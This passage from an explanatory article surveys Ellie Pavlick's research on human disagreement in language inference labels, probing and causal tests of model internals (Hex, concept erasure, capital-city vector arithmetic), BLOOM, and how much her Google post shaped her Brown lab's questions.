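Pavlick and Kwiatkowski regard this result as preliminary, partly because long passages tire people and make their answers more erratic. However, fatigue should spread the ratings out without creating two peaks. Their measure of multiple peaks rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, but the further rise to 0.22 for paragraphs was not significant. This is fairly good evidence that sentences divide people more than single words do, but the additional variance for paragraphs could be mostly due to fatigue.

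A model might already reflect such disagreement, since it gives each label a probability. To check, the researchers fine-tuned BERT on each dataset and compared its probabilities with the human ratings. They used only the 289 pairs on which BERT, the original label and the new majority all agreed, so that BERT would not be penalized for choosing a different answer. Even on these pairs, its probabilities matched the ratings poorly. The log probability of the human answers averaged −21.5, compared with −1.6 for answers drawn at random from BERT's own probabilities. BERT sometimes gave one label nearly all the probability when people disagreed, or spread it across labels when they agreed. Its confidence depended more on the dataset than on the individual pair.

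The majority of the new raters chose the original label for only 65% to 79% of the pairs, depending on the dataset. A probe would not have revealed this problem, because researchers also train and score probes on labels they usually treat as correct.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski therefore proposed scoring models on how well they predict the full range of human answers. One suitable measure is cross-entropy:

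cross-entropy = −(h₁ log m₁ + h₂ log m₂ + h₃ log m₃)

Here h is the share of people who choose each of the three labels, and m is the probability the model assigns to that label. Suppose 60% of people say that a sentence follows and 40% say that it neither follows nor contradicts. A model with the same 60–40 split scores 0.67, and a model that assigns 99% probability to "follows" scores 1.85, where lower is better. Both models would be equally right if measured by ordinary accuracy.

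This kind of evaluation is expensive because every test pair needs many raters. Training on such data would cost even more, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski doubted that it was the ideal solution. People rarely hear many others respond to the same sentence, yet they learn to expect different reactions. The researchers hoped models could learn to do the same from examples with only one or a few labels each.

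In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) doubled the number of raters to 100 per item. They found that models did better on items where people agreed, so a high average score can hide poor results on disputed items. Plank later argued for the term "human label variation" because "disagreement" implies that two answers cannot both be acceptable. She still counted lapses of attention among the causes, so researchers must separate real variation from mistakes.

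Disagreement in human judgments has since become its own field of study. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) presents the third edition of a shared task, in which research teams work on the same problem of learning from conflicting labels. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) addresses how to predict disagreement in ratings on a scale.

Much of the newer work is about toxic language, sentiment and political stance, where it matters who is judging. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, links disagreement to both annotators' identities and task design. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had found two groups of answers without asking what kind of people gave them. Some researchers now prompt language models to answer as people of different backgrounds, but according to the survey, most of this work does not explicitly model how real annotators differ.

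Pavlick also worked on questions that have no good answer. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (2021) is named after one such question, which falsely presupposes that a linguist invented the lightbulb. About 21% of the unanswerable questions studied from Kwiatkowski's Natural Questions dataset were unanswerable because of presuppositions that were false or impossible to verify. For these questions, a useful system should point out the mistaken assumption instead of just failing to answer. Researchers have to examine the questions themselves to find out how often real questions contain a bad assumption, because probing a model could at most show that it registers the assumption.

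## How far the Google post shaped the lab's research

There is good evidence that Pavlick's Google post helped with particular studies, but little that it determined which questions her Brown lab chose to study. The post could have made certain studies possible by giving her models, computers and colleagues that Brown lacked.

### What Google gave her access to

In 2022, Potts and Alic asked Pavlick whether Google let her do things that would be harder in academia. She said it definitely did, and gave the example of working with PaLM, a large language model that Google had announced but not yet released. "I couldn't do that if I wasn't at Google," she said. She added that most doctoral students were complaining that they couldn't work with the newest models because these all came out of industry. Potts replied that Stanford was in the same position.

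Pavlick also valued having hundreds of colleagues at Google who worked on language, compared with a few at Brown. She likened Google to Bell Labs, the telephone company laboratory where researchers invented the transistor, and expected to look back on her time at Google in the same way. But she did not think industry would always be such an exciting place.

The effect of access to PaLM on her published research is less clear. Pavlick's publication list on dblp, a computer science bibliography, runs to early 2024, and none of its titles includes PaLM. She may still have used the model in some of these papers without naming it in the title, or used it mainly to try out ideas.

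The BERT studies depended less on special access, because Google had released BERT publicly. Slobodkin and colleagues reproduced the main pipeline result without working at Google. Google mainly contributed people to that line of work, above all Tenney. Computing power probably mattered more for the MultiBERTs, since training BERT 25 times would have been expensive for a university lab.

Her work with her closest Google collaborators was also concentrated in a short period. In 2019, five of her nine journal and conference publications had Tenney, Das or Kwiatkowski as a coauthor. From 2020 to 2023, only two of 34 did, plus two papers listed only as preprints. The list gives no affiliations, so this count misses other Google coauthors, such as Dan Garrette on the study of verb agreement.

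### From probes to causal tests

The lab's later research on how models work internally grew out of the probing studies and tried to provide the causal evidence those studies lacked.

The connection is clearest in a study of Hex, a board game in which each player tries to build a chain of pieces between two opposite sides. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) examined a program trained with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning board games through self-play. Following Tenney and colleagues, they trained probes on each layer, in this case to detect patterns that Hex players teach to beginners. One pattern is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other and the pieces connect.

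A program might detect a bridge without using it, so the team also built 100 test positions for each pattern. For the helpful patterns, the program would lose unless it played the right moves. By the end of training it passed these tests, but in 25% of the tests for useless cells it still played in cells that could no longer affect the result.

The program's play began to improve before the probes did. This suggests that its search through possible moves found the patterns first and its neural network learned them afterward. But the researchers did not change the network's internal state to see whether its play changed, so they could not establish a causal link. Pavlick told Potts and Alic that the group had found no evidence that learning a concept made the program better at the game.

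Lovering and Pavlick (2022) ran a causal test in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, and all their models failed it. They took their criteria from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that concepts must combine with one another and act as causes in the mind. They generated images in 18 classes with invented names such as "dax". Each class combined a layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), a shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and a clean or fuzzy outline. Systems built on five image models named the classes with about 98% accuracy. Probes could read the three properties from the models' representations, and the researchers could erase one property while leaving the others largely intact.

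For the causal test, the researchers erased one property, such as the layout, and had the system name the image again. Its accuracy on layout should have dropped to about 33%, the level of chance, while it still got the shape and outline right. Instead, accuracy on the erased property stayed far above chance. Either the system was using information other than what the probes had found, or the erasure was incomplete. The erasure method removes only information that a linear probe can read, and the main test removed only the strongest trace of it. When the researchers removed more, accuracy fell for all the properties, including those they wanted to keep.

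### The capital-city experiment

The lab got a clearer positive result in 2023, in the experiment with capital cities that Pavlick later described to Quanta Magazine. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, worked mainly with GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model from OpenAI. Each of its layers includes a *feed-forward network*, a component that calculates a list of numbers and adds it to the model's representation of the next word. The experiment went as follows:

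1. The researchers gave the model a question about the capital of France with the answer "Paris", then asked for the capital of Poland.
2. At each layer, they checked which word the model would predict if it stopped there. At layer 18 the word was "Poland", and at layer 19 it changed to "Warsaw". They saved the list of numbers that the feed-forward network had added at layer 19, here called *o*.
3. They gave the model a meaningless repeating text, "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The obvious next word is "China", and nothing in the text suggests capital cities.
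4. They ran the model on this text again, but replaced the output of the feed-forward networks in layers 18 to 23 with *o*. The model now predicted "Beijing".

In simplified form:

"Poland" + *o* → "Warsaw"

"China" + *o* → "Beijing"

The text was the same in both runs, so the replacement must have caused the new answer.

The method often failed, though. For 248 countries and territories, the correct capital became the model's top prediction only 21.3% of the time, although its average rank rose from about tenth to third. In about 37% of cases the replacement had no real effect, perhaps because the model only weakly associated the country with its capital. Similar lists of numbers made the right word the top prediction 53.5% of the time for capitalizing a word, but only 7.8% for putting a verb in the past tense. In GPT-J, a larger model, capitalizing still worked well, but the effects for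 capital cities and past tense were weaker. The experiment therefore shows only that GPT-2 can retrieve capitals in this general way.

Merullo and colleagues cite the 2019 pipeline paper as earlier evidence of processing stages inside a model, but they focus on how the model uses each update.

The lab has continued in this direction. In a 2023 study, Pavlick, Qinan Yu and Merullo gave models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London". By strengthening or weakening a single component, they could make a model repeat the false answer up to 88% of the time. In 2025, Pavlick and three colleagues found that multilingual models often recall a fact through English and then translate the answer. Two changes to the models' internal state raised recall by more than 35% in the worst-performing language.

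The three main studies in this line did not need Google's models or computers. The researchers on the Hex and concept papers all listed Brown as their affiliation and used its computing center. The paper on capitals lists only Brown and the University of Tübingen as affiliations. The Hex experiments took about 24 hours on a consumer graphics card and used programs that another researcher had already published. A separate group with access to the original, larger AlphaZero studied chess and reported similar findings.

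### Where the questions came from

Pavlick told Quanta Magazine that when she was starting her research program at Brown, her group decided that meaning must involve concepts. In this view, to use the word "apple" meaningfully, a model needs an internal representation of an apple that plays a causal role in what it does. She was looking back six years later, but her publication record supports her account. As a doctoral student, she was already publishing on how adjectives change the meaning of nouns.

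Even one of the main joint studies with Google, Pavlick's 2019 study with Kwiatkowski, grew out of an older question. She told Potts and Alic that natural language inference had bothered her since her doctorate. When she checked crowdworkers' answers that she was planning to reject, she could often see their point. The 2019 study investigated this kind of disagreement.

In the same interview, she called the Google post a "bonus" and explained why she had never seriously considered working only in industry. At a university she can move from linguistics to cognitive science or neuroscience whenever a question requires it, without anyone's approval. At a company she would have to persuade her employer to hire the right people, or look for them elsewhere.

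Her collaborations at Brown show this freedom. With the roboticist Stefanie Tellex, she worked on robots that find objects from spoken or written descriptions. With the neuroscientist Michael Frank, she compared the mechanisms of a language model with brain circuits involved in working memory. Another project trained a model to predict where simulated objects would move next, then tested whether its representations distinguished verbs such as "roll" and "slide". She would have liked to use real robots, but the available ones could not hand over the objects they picked up.

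Google colleagues influenced the lab's methods. The Hex study started from Tenney's probes, and when Pavlick listed the research on causal tests that excited her, she included the work of Been Kim, then at Google. She also named Mycal Tucker of MIT and Yonatan Belinkov, so these ideas were not unique to Google. Pavlick may understate the influence of an employer she liked. But the dates support her account, since several of the lab's central questions are older than the post.

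### BLOOM and research inside companies

Although Pavlick benefited from Google's resources, she told Potts and Alic that it "deeply bothers" her that so much research happens in industry. Her main objection was that this was bad for science, rather than that it was unfair. She had joined BigScience, an international effort to build a large model that anyone could study.

The project produced BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model trained on 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The *BLOOM* paper (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) lists Pavlick fourth among the major contributors and also in the group for evaluation and interpretability. More than 1,200 people registered for the project, and a French public grant provided the computing time.

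BLOOM is also the 176-billion-parameter model in the study of capitals. The replacement experiment used GPT-2, but Merullo and colleagues used BLOOM to find out when a model needs its feed-forward networks. They removed 24 of these networks, with 39 billion parameters in total, and asked the model about the colors of objects. Accuracy dropped by 17% when the model could copy the answer from the prompt, and by 73%, to 1%, when it also had to capitalize the word. This experiment requires access to the model's parameters, so only people inside Google could have run or checked it with PaLM.

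Le Scao and colleagues argue more broadly that the cost of large models excludes most researchers from building and evaluating them, and that companies' claims about the technology can distort research priorities. They write that EleutherAI was the only noncorporate group outside China developing large language models when BigScience began. They did not measure how a company post changes what a professor studies. A company can still influence a lab by deciding which models outsiders may inspect. Google's release of BERT, for example, gave researchers everywhere, including those at Brown, a model to work on for years.

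### Funding, students and recent joint papers

Public money supported much of the lab's causal work. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the Hex study acknowledges funding from both DARPA and the Office of Naval Research. These acknowledgments cover particular projects, so they don't rule out other support from Google. But neither the papers nor Pavlick's interviews describe Google choosing a question for the lab, blocking a study or asking for a different conclusion.

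The closest recent ties are through younger researchers. Pavlick said in 2022 that most of her students wanted to go into industry and that she encouraged them, partly because they would earn much more. Roma Patel, who wrote papers with her and Tellex from 2019 to 2022, later worked at Google DeepMind. Michael Lepori, a doctoral researcher at Brown, has also done research at DeepMind.

All three co-wrote *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) with Ishita Dasgupta of Google DeepMind. Pavlick lists only Brown as her affiliation, and the acknowledged funding came from the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research. The researchers tested whether language models distinguish events that are probable, improbable, impossible or nonsensical, such as chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or "yesterday". They subtracted a model's representations of one kind of sentence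 from those of another, averaged the differences, and used the resulting direction to classify new sentences. In models with at least two billion parameters, this worked at least as well as using the probability the model gave to the sentence.

The study combines several of Pavlick's earlier interests. Nonsense became distinguishable in earlier layers than subtler differences, much as grammatical tasks had followed an order in the 2019 paper. The same directions helped predict disagreement between people. For example, 53% of participants thought that someone could stay awake for five days, and the method predicted 67%. The evidence that these directions affect what a model writes is still preliminary.

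Lepori's other work at Google DeepMind did not include Pavlick. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) examines why a model may answer that a man going fishing can use an ATM at the "bank" he walks to. It proposes that later words sometimes draw on the model's representation of "bank" before that representation reflects the meaning "riverbank". ML Anthology's *Lepori, Michael A* lists two papers from 2024 and 2025 with Pavlick, and another from 2024 with Ghandeharioun but not Pavlick.

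Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, return to the difference between having information and using it. They showed models long sequences of words generated by moving around a hidden grid. The models' representations came to match the grid, but the models could rarely use it to follow a simple rule, such as "move two steps down". Even on a small grid, accuracy was only about 40%, while some models exceeded 75% when the prompt described the grid. The researchers call information "inert" if a probe can read it but the model doesn't use it for the task. Pavlick had made the same distinction in 2022, so her lab's ideas may also have influenced the work at Google, although many other interpretability researchers make it too.
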